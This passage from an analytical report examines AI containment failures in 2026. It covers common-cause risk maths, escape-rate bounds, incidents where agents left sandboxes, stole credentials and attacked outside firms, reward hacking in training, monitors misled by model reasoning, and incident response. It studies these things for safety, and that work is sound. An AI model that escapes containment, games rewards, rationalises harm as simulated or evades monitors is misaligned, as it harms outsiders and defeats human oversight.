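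Real safeguards usually fall in between. Suppose each layer fails with probability p, and a share b of those failures are common-cause failures, in which one cause defeats every layer at once. The probability that all n layers fail is then roughly bp + ((1 − b)p)ⁿ. With three layers, p = 0.1 and b = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.09³ ≈ 0.0107. For three independent layers it would be 0.001, so the shared cause makes total failure more than ten times as likely.

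| Number of layers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.0107 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |
| 10 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0100 |

Adding layers beyond the third barely reduces the chance of failure, because the shared cause defeats every layer at once one time in a hundred. Halving the probability of the shared cause would reduce the failure probability for three layers to about 0.006, which is lower than any number of extra layers could bring it.

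A shared cause can also change which problem looks most urgent. Suppose a quarter of the open networks in the fault tree above result from a misunderstanding that also makes the check useless, perhaps because the engineer who wrote the check was told to test the wrong network. The probability of the direct route then rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.006, making it more likely than the route through the package service.

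Several shared causes are plausible in AI systems, and the incidents of 2026 provide evidence for most of them.

| Shared cause | What it can defeat together | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief about the set-up | Network rules, monitoring and later searches | Anthropic believed its tests were offline, did not monitor them live, and at first overlooked some affected runs |
| One supplier | Tests at several developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all had incidents in tests involving Irregular |
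| A shared host or shared credentials | Sandbox, supervisor and logs | OpenAI's agents read secrets belonging to its security monitoring tool |
| Pressure to meet a deadline | Checks, responses to alerts and decisions to stop | Plausible at OpenAI, but nobody has shown it |
| A more capable agent | Every layer that developers tested against weaker models | Claude Mythos Preview solved all the tasks in AISI's escape benchmark, including those that had defeated earlier models |
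| Similar models | An agent's own judgement and the model that checks it | Language models tend to make the same mistakes |

Researchers have measured the last of these causes most directly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, especially among accurate models and those that share a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors become more similar as models become more capable. Harder questions do not seem to explain the trend.

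*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives a formula for the probability that two models checking the same claim both accept it when it is false. If the models accept a false claim with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, that probability is p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). For error rates of 10 and 5 per cent, the result is 0.5 per cent if the errors are independent and 5 per cent if the weaker model makes every error the better one makes. With a correlation of 0.25, about what the paper reports for models' written answers, it is 2.1 per cent.

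Using a checker from a different family of models helped little when Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models. In one comparison, they read the models' judgements from their internal activity. Using a different family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models, that share rose from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. The models' own error rates mattered at least as much as the overlap, so a developer would do better to choose an accurate monitor than one that merely comes from another company. The test used simple true-or-false claims, and errors may overlap more when one model judges another's work.

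Alignment techniques may share weaknesses too. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven general failure modes, such as a model pretending to be aligned during training. The three techniques that are easiest to add to current models have nearly the same weaknesses, and six of the seven are vulnerable if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. These conclusions come from argument rather than experiment, and some are questionable. For example, their table marks one technique, iterated amplification, as safe from deception and collusion, but they write elsewhere that it may be prone to both.

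### Six runs in 141,006

Developers run so many tests that even rare failures become likely. Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into outside systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer would have a 4 per cent chance of at least one such run in 1,000, and about a 99 per cent chance in 100,000. If each run had a one in a thousand chance of an escape, the figure for three independent layers, Anthropic could have expected about 141 escapes in the runs it first searched.

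However, the rate is a poor forecast. Four of the six runs were repeats of one evaluation in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so the search found only three separate incidents, or one in 47,000 runs. With so few incidents, a standard 95 per cent interval for the true rate is wide, from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The interval also assumes the incidents are independent, but all three happened in one partner's test environments. An open connection puts every run in an environment at risk, so incidents are likely to cluster.

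The search also missed a seventh run, from January. Anthropic found it later, and found no others of similar severity in about 481 million transcripts. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the first rate, but the larger total includes training runs and tests that had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

Someone planning a hacking test needs to know how often a model attacks outsiders specifically when the connection is open and the task is hard to finish. If only 1,000 of the original runs met both conditions, six attacks in those runs would be a rate of one in 167.

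Failure rates also vary from model to model. Anthropic simulated the hacking exercise with eight of its models, and the share of runs with a severely harmful action ranged from 12 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 to 82 per cent for Claude Mythos 5. In a separate simulation, the share of runs in which a model tried to leave its sandbox ranged from zero for Claude Mythos 5.1 to 70 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sonnet 4.6 took severely harmful actions in only 27 per cent of the hacking runs, so a model that does fairly well in one test may do badly in another. The rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because the program running the simulations actively tries to provoke bad behaviour.

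### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a developer runs a test n times and no agent escapes. If the true chance of an escape is p per run, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, set this equal to 0.05:

0.95 = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large.

After a series of runs with no escapes, the 95 per cent upper bound is the escape rate above which the developer would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one escape. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 clean runs and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. A developer who then starts 100,000 runs could still get up to about 100 escapes without contradicting the clean record.

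Small samples show very little. For the three failed attempts to get out through OpenAI's rebuilt package service on 6 July, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63 per cent on the chance that an attempt succeeds.

Testing alone cannot show that a failure rate is very low. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites the US rule that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying and landing safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. To show this through flight tests, engineers would need about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of flying for one aircraft. They instead calculate such rates by combining the failure rates of redundant parts, so they have to show that the parts fail independently.

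The 3/n bound also requires the test runs to be independent and to resemble real use. A thousand runs of the same ten tasks provide little information about an eleventh. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, and the formula cannot correct for this. Anthropic warns that future models may behave better when they recognise a test, which would make the bound too low. But in its simulations of the 2026 incidents, recognition seemed to make harmful actions more likely.

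An agent's attempts are not independent if it learns from its failures. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sends fraudulent emails and uses the first 100 failures to improve the next attempt. Treating those attempts as independent underestimates the chance that one eventually succeeds. OpenAI's agents shared their failures on a message board, so they could also learn from one another's. When agents can learn this way, a long record without a containment failure may mean only that they are still searching for a way past the safeguards.

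### Recent attempts to calculate risk

The most detailed risk models published so far concern criminals and governments that use AI to attack computers, rather than agents that escape. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine of them, ranging from amateur phishing to state espionage. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given success at the step before.

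To estimate how AI changes these numbers, they used two sets of hacking tasks and asked experts what each figure would be if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks up to a given difficulty. Nine human experts each made 50 estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the estimates by playing five imaginary experts, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

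Expected yearly damage was higher with the AI available in October 2025 than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It was lower in the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. This decrease may be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the starting estimates, which lowered the average.

The totals are very uncertain. In the one scenario that both groups estimated, their figures for the increase in total risk differed by a factor of more than ten in places. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the humans' on average, but some of their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower. Errors compound when analysts multiply estimates together, so if four factors are each double their true value, the total is 16 times its true value. Murray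 and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

*From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) calculates residual risk for agents themselves, meaning the risk that remains with safeguards in place. The formula is F × R × E × S × A ÷ K, where F is how often the threat arises, R is how reachable the system is, E is how easy it is to exploit, S is the severity of the final outcome and A is how far the harm spreads on the way. K measures the effect of the safeguards as the chance of catastrophe without them divided by the chance with them. It comes from a simulation in which the system moves between states such as safe, compromised, contained and catastrophic. The calculation also includes a small penalty for time spent in a degraded state that nobody can observe.

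They applied the formula to a warehouse robot that receives corrupted sensor readings and to a bank's agent that receives a corrupted loan record.

| | Warehouse robot | Bank agent |
|---|---|---|
| Severity (input) | 1,800,000 | 900,000 |
| Spread of harm (input) | 1.65 | 1.25 |
| Effect of safeguards, K | 1.527 | 1.339 |
| Chance of catastrophe with safeguards | 0.506 | 0.223 |
| Residual risk score | 2,563,283 | 966,412 |

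The chances of catastrophe apply only to the three quarters of a second after the failure begins, not to every movement the robot makes. Multiplying them by K gives the chances without the safeguards, which reduced the risk from about 77 to 51 per cent for the robot and from about 30 to 22 per cent for the bank agent.

The seven-digit score is much less informative. Karim and colleagues have not calibrated it to money or physical damage, and intend it only for comparisons. Even the comparison between the robot and the bank agent mostly reflects the values chosen for severity and spread. Those values alone would make the robot's score 2.64 times the bank agent's, and the final scores differ by a factor of 2.65.

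Karim and colleagues also weakened one safeguard at a time, which is a better use of the method. The robot's score rose most when they weakened detection or the response to a failure, and the bank agent's rose most when they weakened detection. This could help a team decide what to improve, but only if the simulated failure rates are realistic. The formula also treats threat frequency, severity and the other terms in the numerator as independent, and Karim and colleagues do not claim to model dependence fully.

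### Are such numbers worth having?

With numbers, a developer can compare very different scenarios and see which step contributes most to the risk. Numbers also make mistakes easier to find. Murray and colleagues point out in their paper on methods that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the yearly figures show none, reviewers know to re-examine the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

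This kind of calculation adds up frequency times consequence for every possible event. Gutfraind and Bier object that it is impractical against an adversary who adapts. Any event the analyst leaves out also counts as zero, so a fault tree without OpenAI's package service would have given a low number and false reassurance. Gutfraind and Bier prefer measures that do not need probabilities, such as wide safety margins, several different kinds of filter, and designs that enter a safe state when something unexpected happens.

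Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) add in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that an AI model may fail in ways that nobody's diagram included. They still want estimates, but in bands that each cover roughly a factor of ten. The result of the fault tree above would then be "between one in a thousand and one in a hundred" rather than 0.006. Broad bands also reduce the risk of what Touzet and colleagues call quantitative bias, in which people trust a figure because it looks precise.

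Rough estimates are enough to distinguish a scenario that requires three rare mistakes from one that requires a single forgotten setting. They are much weaker evidence that a test is safe, especially if the analyst assumes the layers are independent.

Touzet and colleagues studied five industries, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Such guarantees are hard to give for an AI model, because nobody fully understands how it works, but easier to give for parts of the containment system. For example, before a test that could harm outsiders, a developer can require that the sandbox have no physical connection to the internet, however unlikely it considers an escape.

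## How do containment and failure analysis work with alignment research and robustness testing?

A developer can disconnect a sandbox from the internet, but nobody can yet guarantee how the model inside will behave if the connection turns out to be open. Containment, failure mode analysis, alignment research and robustness testing each rest on an assumption that may be false, and each can catch failures that another misses.

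| Practice | What it assumes | Evidence it yields | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | The barriers work, and the agent cannot get round them | Which attacks the barriers have withstood so far | Misalignment, because an agent that tries to attack outsiders cannot reach them |
| Failure mode analysis | Analysts can think of the important failures in advance | A ranked list of failures, causes and missing safeguards | A gap in containment that no monitor would report |
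| Alignment research | Good conduct in training and tests carries over to new situations | How often a model chooses harmful actions, and some of the reasons | A gap in containment, because the agent does not use it |
| Robustness testing | Test conditions resemble the conditions of use | Which changes in conditions make a model behave badly | Misalignment that appears only under pressure, such as an impossible task |

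The practices benefit from one another only if people share the results. For example, Anthropic requires testers to confirm that each task can be solved, a containment measure based on a finding about alignment.

### How the models behaved once containment had failed

In Anthropic's four incidents the network was already open, so only the model's own conduct protected outsiders. The models had often written that the internet was a simulation. Anthropic used resampling to test whether that belief explained the attacks. Its researchers stopped a transcript at a chosen action, sometimes edited what the model had just seen, and let the model continue from there many times. If an edit changes what the model does, the edited fact probably mattered.

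The model examined most closely was Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded the malicious package. When separate copies of the model were shown each result from the incident on its own, they judged 79 per cent to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly acknowledged such signs after only about 1 per cent of its actions. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but rarely did so while working on the task. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justifies continuing.

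The researchers then returned to the point just before the model committed to the upload and strengthened the evidence that the internet was real. The model wrote that its target might be real in 88 per cent of the new runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead with the upload in about 45 per cent of them, the same as before. Its stated belief about the simulation therefore explains little of its behaviour. Anthropic calls this second fault recklessness, a willingness to keep working on a task even when doing so could cause harm. Only telling the model outright that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22 per cent of runs.

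Questioning the model was less reliable than watching what it did. When the researchers interrupted Mythos 5 to ask whether it might be causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13 per cent of cases. This rose to 27 per cent when they described the question as a private note that its operators would not read.

Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, accepted that the company it was attacking was real, but in 75 per cent of samples it also said that it had permission. It acted against the company in about two thirds of runs, and adding a record showing that the company was years old hardly changed this. A notice on the company's system forbidding access reduced the rate to 23 per cent of runs, nearly all of which involved only reading. A firm instruction from the operator reduced it to zero.

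So a sentence about permission might have prevented that attack. None of the four original prompts stated which systems were out of bounds. Anthropic now requires every prompt for such a test to state this, and to give an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than a claim about the environment that may be false.

Instructions can lose their effect over time, though. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 of the limits of its task immediately before a harmful action, it stopped in 90 per cent of runs. When the reminder came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40 per cent. The original run lasted nearly 1,900 actions, so a rule stated once at the start might have had little effect by the end. However, the researchers added the reminders to a transcript in which the model was already misbehaving, and a rule might work better if it were there from the beginning.

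The same limitation affects the other resampling results. Claude models also simulated the computers the agent contacted in the longer continuations, and other models classified most of the outcomes. Comparisons between edited and unedited runs are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

Good conduct can also fail when the containment system gives the model no way to carry it out. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to end the run, but the command failed because Anthropic had misconfigured the software around the model. The model tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and between attempts it broke into other people's systems. An FMEA could list "the agent cannot end its task" as a failure mode, and testing the command before each run would take little effort.

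In Anthropic's simulation of the hacking exercise, two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better than Mythos 5. They still took severely harmful actions in about three runs in ten, so no developer should rely on either of them as the only barrier. In about a quarter of its harmful runs, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it met were bots or actors.

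### Which monitors would have caught the attacks

Monitors connect containment with alignment because they watch for bad conduct and can trigger a shutdown. Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of the three incidents it had studied in depth.

| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Internal research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking in released models | Blocks the session | Blocks the session | Blocks the session |
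| Check on each action in the coding product Claude Code | Blocks 66% of actions | Blocks 55% | Blocks 7% |
| Review of transcripts after the event | Flags about 1% of actions | Flags about 50% during the attack | Flags the incident, but probably only because the model wrote about the harm |
| New live monitor for escapes | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it |

The filter in the first row does well because it blocks almost anything that looks like hacking, which also makes it unusable in a test of hacking ability. It would have stopped all three exercises near the start, before any model had done anything wrong. The check on each action can miss real attacks because it is instructed not to block legitimate security exercises, and the internal model's attack looked very much like one.

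Mythos 5's reasoning misled the review after the event. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 to about 50 per cent. Always removing the reasoning would not be a good solution, since the review caught the internal model largely because of what that model wrote. A developer could instead run the review twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises an alarm.

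The live monitor has the best record, but Anthropic built it after the incidents and with escapes in mind, so its success on these three transcripts is weaker evidence that it would catch an attack that looks different.

### Training flaws and impossible tasks

Agents test a sandbox's limits more when they cannot finish their work inside it. At OpenAI, each of the 198 ExploitGym tasks that no model had solved was more than 40 times as likely to appear on the agents' message board as a solved one. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to reason. Hard tasks keep agents working longer, so the figures do not separate the effect of an impossible task from that of having more time to look around.

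Training had already rewarded similar behaviour. In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that showed a particular update time, on a website with no way to set the time. The agent explored its environment, gained administrator control of the machine and used it to change the time. Training rewarded this as a success, which made the behaviour more likely in future. In another task, an agent had to recreate a hidden program by comparing outputs. It was also rewarded after it instead broke into the place where the program was stored and copied it.

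OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs that produced the main attacking model and found that this kind of probing increased during the run. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious messages, such as those that shared data, became much more common. The sandbox therefore had to contain a model that had practised getting around its limits during training.

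Anthropic has had trouble with flawed training tasks too. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding too many disclaimers to satisfy a reward for honesty. In April, it stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and, during that time, flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments for problems such as broken tasks or exploitable rewards. Human reviewers had dismissed some of the automatic warnings as false alarms, much as OpenAI's on-call staff let a run continue after a correct alert.

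To study the effects of such flaws, Qi, Wright and colleagues (*Training a misaligned reward seeker*, 2026) trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's own training environments that they knew to be exploitable. Models had already exploited some of these environments in real training runs, and Anthropic's quality checks had identified the rest. The researchers tested the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, in simulations based on the incidents at OpenAI and AISI, in which another model generated all tool responses. They also tested the model from before this training.

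Hacker-Opus broke out of its simulated sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside organisations to get the answers to its test. The original version of the model never launched an unauthorised attack. In one simulation, Hacker-Opus carried on after describing its target as real. In another, it attacked Hugging Face even after finding notes by an earlier agent that had considered the attack and stopped for ethical reasons. In Anthropic's later, simplified version of the Hugging Face scenario, a Claude model trained to exploit rewards attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

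This is good evidence that reward hacking in training can make a model willing to attack outsiders, because the researchers compared the same model before and after that training. It is much weaker evidence about what caused the real incidents, because all 80 environments in the experiment were exploitable, while Anthropic flagged a little over a tenth of its normal ones, and some of those for other reasons. Qi and colleagues call reward hacking only a plausible risk factor.

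In the same experiment, Hacker-Opus behaved well in tests with no obvious score to win, and the researchers found no sign that it tried to protect itself or sabotage research. They concluded that ordinary behavioural tests would barely reveal that anything was wrong with it. A developer who used only those tests might choose a sandbox too weak for the model.

The effect may depend on how the training is done. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a follow-up by AISI researchers to an earlier Anthropic study, reports inconsistent results. When the training strongly penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour, its misconduct spread less to other situations, but its chain of thought more often misrepresented what it was doing. The researchers suspect that the two are connected. If so, a training method that limits the spread of misconduct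 could make the remaining misconduct harder for a monitor to detect.

Training can also make a model less likely to try to get around its containment. Anthropic has built tasks that an obstacle makes impossible, and it rewards the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with early examples of these tasks and another without them. The version trained without them did slightly worse in alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it.

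Anthropic now regards this as a mistake. In a later experiment, its researchers took a half-trained copy of the model that averaged 5.2 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst). Further training with a wider set of alignment tasks lowered the score to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model. The choice between the two versions probably looked like a minor trade-off between convenience and a small change in test scores, and nobody appears to have considered how it could affect a test with an open network.

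### Robustness tests as a source of failure modes

Robustness tests can show analysts failures that nobody has listed. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI created a test of how often a model attacks systems outside its task during ExploitGym. It compared the short, generic instructions that researchers normally use with the instructions and tools that customers get. In preliminary experiments, the customer version reduced such attacks by a factor of more than 100. (OpenAI attributes the result to ChatGPT's set-up in one passage and to Codex's in another, so it is unclear which product it tested.)

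That is a large improvement for something as easy to add as a set of instructions, but the remaining risk depends on the starting rate. If agents attacked outside systems in 10 per cent of runs, a hundredfold reduction would still leave about 100 attacks in 100,000 runs. Instructions also do not block anything, so a model that ignores them has the same access as before.

The result should also worry an analyst, because it means a model's good conduct may depend heavily on instructions that researchers routinely leave out. Running the model without those instructions then becomes a failure mode with a high occurrence score. This happens every day at an AI company, often for good reason, since researchers want to measure what the model can do without restraints.

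Anthropic's tests before release omitted two important conditions that were present in the incidents. Claude Fable 5 had shown biased reasoning in a business simulation, where it justified fixing prices after calling the practice unethical. But Anthropic had never run a hacking exercise that both mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world and had no permitted solution. It has now added such an exercise and is preparing tests with thousands of turns, impossible tasks and several agents.

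Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent, such as an open network or a missing file, produce 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations in all. A failure analysis can help testers choose which combinations to try. The worked FMEA listed the open network and the impossible task separately. A team that asked what would happen if both occurred together would have had a good reason to simulate that pair. The test results can then change the analysis. For instance, if reminders become much less effective within three turns, a team should give a poor score to any safeguard that consists of an instruction at the start of a long run.

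### Sealed tests and realistic tests

A sealed sandbox is the safest place to test an agent, but the most informative test may need the real internet. AISI chose realism and gave its agents internet access, which was its standard practice in cybersecurity tests at the time but no longer is. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs.

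AISI learned something it could not have learned from a sealed test, but it imposed the test on people who had not agreed to take part. Anthropic's simulation gave a rate of 82 per cent for the same model, about four times AISI's rate. The two tests set different tasks and counted different kinds of action, so the gap does not measure the effect of realism, but it does show that anyone who used one rate to predict the other could be badly misled.

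A sealed test underestimates the danger if a model behaves better because it suspects it is being tested, and overestimates the danger if the model behaves worse because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Results from Anthropic's simulations suggested that the tests overestimated the danger.

Training may make models too ready to believe that nobody can get hurt. Anthropic points out that many of its training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure where it is may have learned to assume that it is in one. In about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused a reckless or dishonest act on the grounds that it was in a simulation. That is only one episode in 4,000, though a long training run contains a great many episodes. A model that treats every setting as a simulation is dangerous if its containment is faulty, and testers make this error more likely when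 they wrongly tell it that it has no internet access.

A more convincing simulation would help but is difficult to build. In Anthropic's version, a language model wrote the messages that supposedly came from humans, and the agents may have noticed. Resampling a real transcript is a useful compromise because the agent sees evidence from the real internet without being connected to it. However, this method can only show how a model continues from situations that other runs have already reached.

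Some tests will still require a live internet connection. Anthropic intends to decide case by case whether outside testers can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its permitted scope. A developer should at least run a sealed version of the test first. If the agent often breaks the rules there, the developer has enough reason to keep it off the internet. Good behaviour in the sealed version, however, would not prove that the live test is safe.

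### Do different methods fail together?

Most research on shared weaknesses compares alignment techniques with each other, or models with each other. A developer who combines alignment training, monitoring and a sandbox also needs to know whether a single cause can make all three fail.

The Mythos 5 incident is the clearest example of alignment and monitoring failing together. The same biased reasoning that helped the model justify its attack also led the monitor to classify the attack as harmless. Adding another monitor that read the same reasoning might not have helped. A plain network rule would probably have worked, because no argument in a chain of thought can open a closed network connection.

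Mistakes in training can also weaken several methods at once. Anthropic found that some of its training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised models for what they wrote in their chains of thought. It tries hard to avoid this because a model trained this way may learn to hide its reasoning. Alignment researchers and monitors would then both be relying on misleading chains of thought.

Even a good containment measure can do harm if developers use it carelessly in training. A live monitor that ends a run when an agent probes its sandbox may teach the model to probe in ways the monitor does not detect. Anthropic therefore modified its monitor before using it in training environments. The same risk is a reason to keep some checks out of training and use them only for testing, so that models have no chance to adapt to them.

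OpenAI recommends several overlapping and independent controls for each security objective, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once. This is sound advice, but the controls' independence has to be shown, for example by checking what each one reads or depends on. A closed connection, a monitor of actions and a monitor of reasoning have less in common than three monitors that read the same transcript, although an agent could still defeat all three by taking over the computer that runs them.

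### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) combines all this evidence to argue that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do serious harm without being noticed. It then argues that the known forms of misalignment would cause little expected harm, and that severe misalignment across all situations is very unlikely to have escaped detection. Finally, it claims that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. In the worst case, where a model has severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything it does, the report calls the safeguards only "somewhat likely" to work.

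Anthropic rated the overall risk as low. A security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the previous rating was "very low". Another commentary, *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies the lack of covert capabilities as the argument's most important claim.

METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) came to a similar view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring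 was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or sandboxes. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review, though it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Because the reviewers could see only the evidence Anthropic chose to include, their doubts are more informative than their agreement.

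If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, the argument for low risk will weaken with each more capable model, even if nothing else gets worse. This may already be happening in a related area. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR far more access, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

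Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities relevant to AI R&D are also becoming harder to measure. A developer that relies on a model being too weak to cause a disaster therefore needs to treat that weakness like any other safeguard and ask how it would detect its loss. An automatic check can find a forgotten network rule in seconds, but nobody has an equally reliable check for hidden abilities.

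### What should come first?

People who accept most of this evidence still disagree about where developers should put their effort. Some emphasise ordinary security. OpenAI writes that the fundamentals, such as giving each program only the access it needs and separating systems from one another, "remain as vital as ever". In the spring of 2026, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Such work has the advantage that engineers already know how to do it and can check the result. A closed connection would have prevented every incident in Irregular's environment, whatever the models' aims.

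Neither company claims that the fundamentals are enough. OpenAI's agents escaped through flaws that nobody knew about, and a useful agent eventually has to work outside the sandbox. An agent that manages a company's servers, for example, must have enough access to damage them. Network rules can limit the damage, but much of the safety has to come from how the model uses its access.

That is the strongest reason for putting alignment first. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, thought that most current models were fairly well aligned but was still very worried about future ones (evhub, 2025, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*). The incidents happened after he wrote this, and they give less reason for comfort about the models of 2026. Anthropic concluded afterwards that Claude should behave properly when the other layers fail, and that training extremely powerful models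 to do so reliably is an unsolved problem.

A developer cannot rely on alignment that nobody knows how to measure. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training has improved a model's aims or only taught it to do well on the tests. This is a practical concern, because Hacker-Opus passed ordinary tests and then attacked simulated companies to get a better score.

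In 2017, Babcock and colleagues took a position between these two, describing containment as a way to gain time for research on safer models. The incidents support this position, as does METR's view that present safety comes mostly from models' limited capabilities. The time containment gains depends on how fast models improve. Developers can gain more by slowing down, and in 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed some of their training to work on safety.

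Much of the disagreement is about how hard the remaining problems are. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that a company like Anthropic could manage them if developers mainly need to care about safety and run their operations extremely well. If the problems go well beyond that, Mowshowitz thinks the outlook is grim for everyone. The incidents in Irregular's environment look like the first kind of problem from the outside, since somebody left a connection open. The resampling experiments show the second kind, because Mythos 5 often went ahead even after writing that its target might be real.

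Priorities should therefore depend on the decision at hand. Before next week's hacking test, an engineer can do more good by sealing the sandbox and testing the stop command than by studying the model's motives, because both measures work even if those motives are bad. A company planning its research for the next few years has more reason to favour work on alignment and on better ways to measure it, because its models will keep getting better at finding flaws in sandboxes and its customers will keep asking for agents that work outside them.

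## What should happen after containment fails, and who checks?

An escaped agent can do more damage the longer it runs, so a developer needs to decide beforehand who will stop it and how. The order of the steps also matters, because wiping a machine before copying its files may destroy the only record of what the agent did. If engineers restart a service without replacing its keys, the next agent may get in with the old ones.

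OpenAI took most of the steps between 19 and 29 July 2026, after its agents attacked the company's own infrastructure. Times are in UTC and come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Step | What OpenAI did | When |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Security monitoring raised an alert about unusual activity by accounts linked to the package service | 19 July, 12:03 |
| Decide and stop | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs | 19 July, 17:37 |
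| Revoke access | Responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | First hours of 20 July |
| Notify | OpenAI told Hugging Face, then the public | 20 and 21 July |
| Widen the stop | OpenAI halted all training and use of the main attacking model and models derived from it | 25 July |
| Check the stop | Staff found and shut down one more version | 29 July |

### From the alert to the stop

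Agents did harm in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first stop. They read the company's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert, took over a host computer after nearly four hours, and created another administrator account 50 minutes later.

Under OpenAI's later rule, staff must pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This reverses the burden of proof, so responders can no longer let a test continue merely because they see no need to stop it, as they did on 27 June. If they had applied the rule on 19 July, the deadline would have passed at 12:33, before any of the three actions above.

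The rule might not have worked so neatly, because OpenAI describes it as part of its system for monitoring agents' reasoning, and the July alert came from a different security tool. Responders also have to know what to pause, and OpenAI only later connected the alert to ExploitGym. Until then, the safe choice would have been to pause every test that used the package service. That would have interrupted a lot of unrelated work, but a narrower pause is hard to justify when nobody knows which agents are responsible.

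People also need time to react. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors finding something worrying. If staff then take half an hour to decide what to do, the total could reach an hour. That would have been quick enough on 19 July, but it may be too slow for faster agents.

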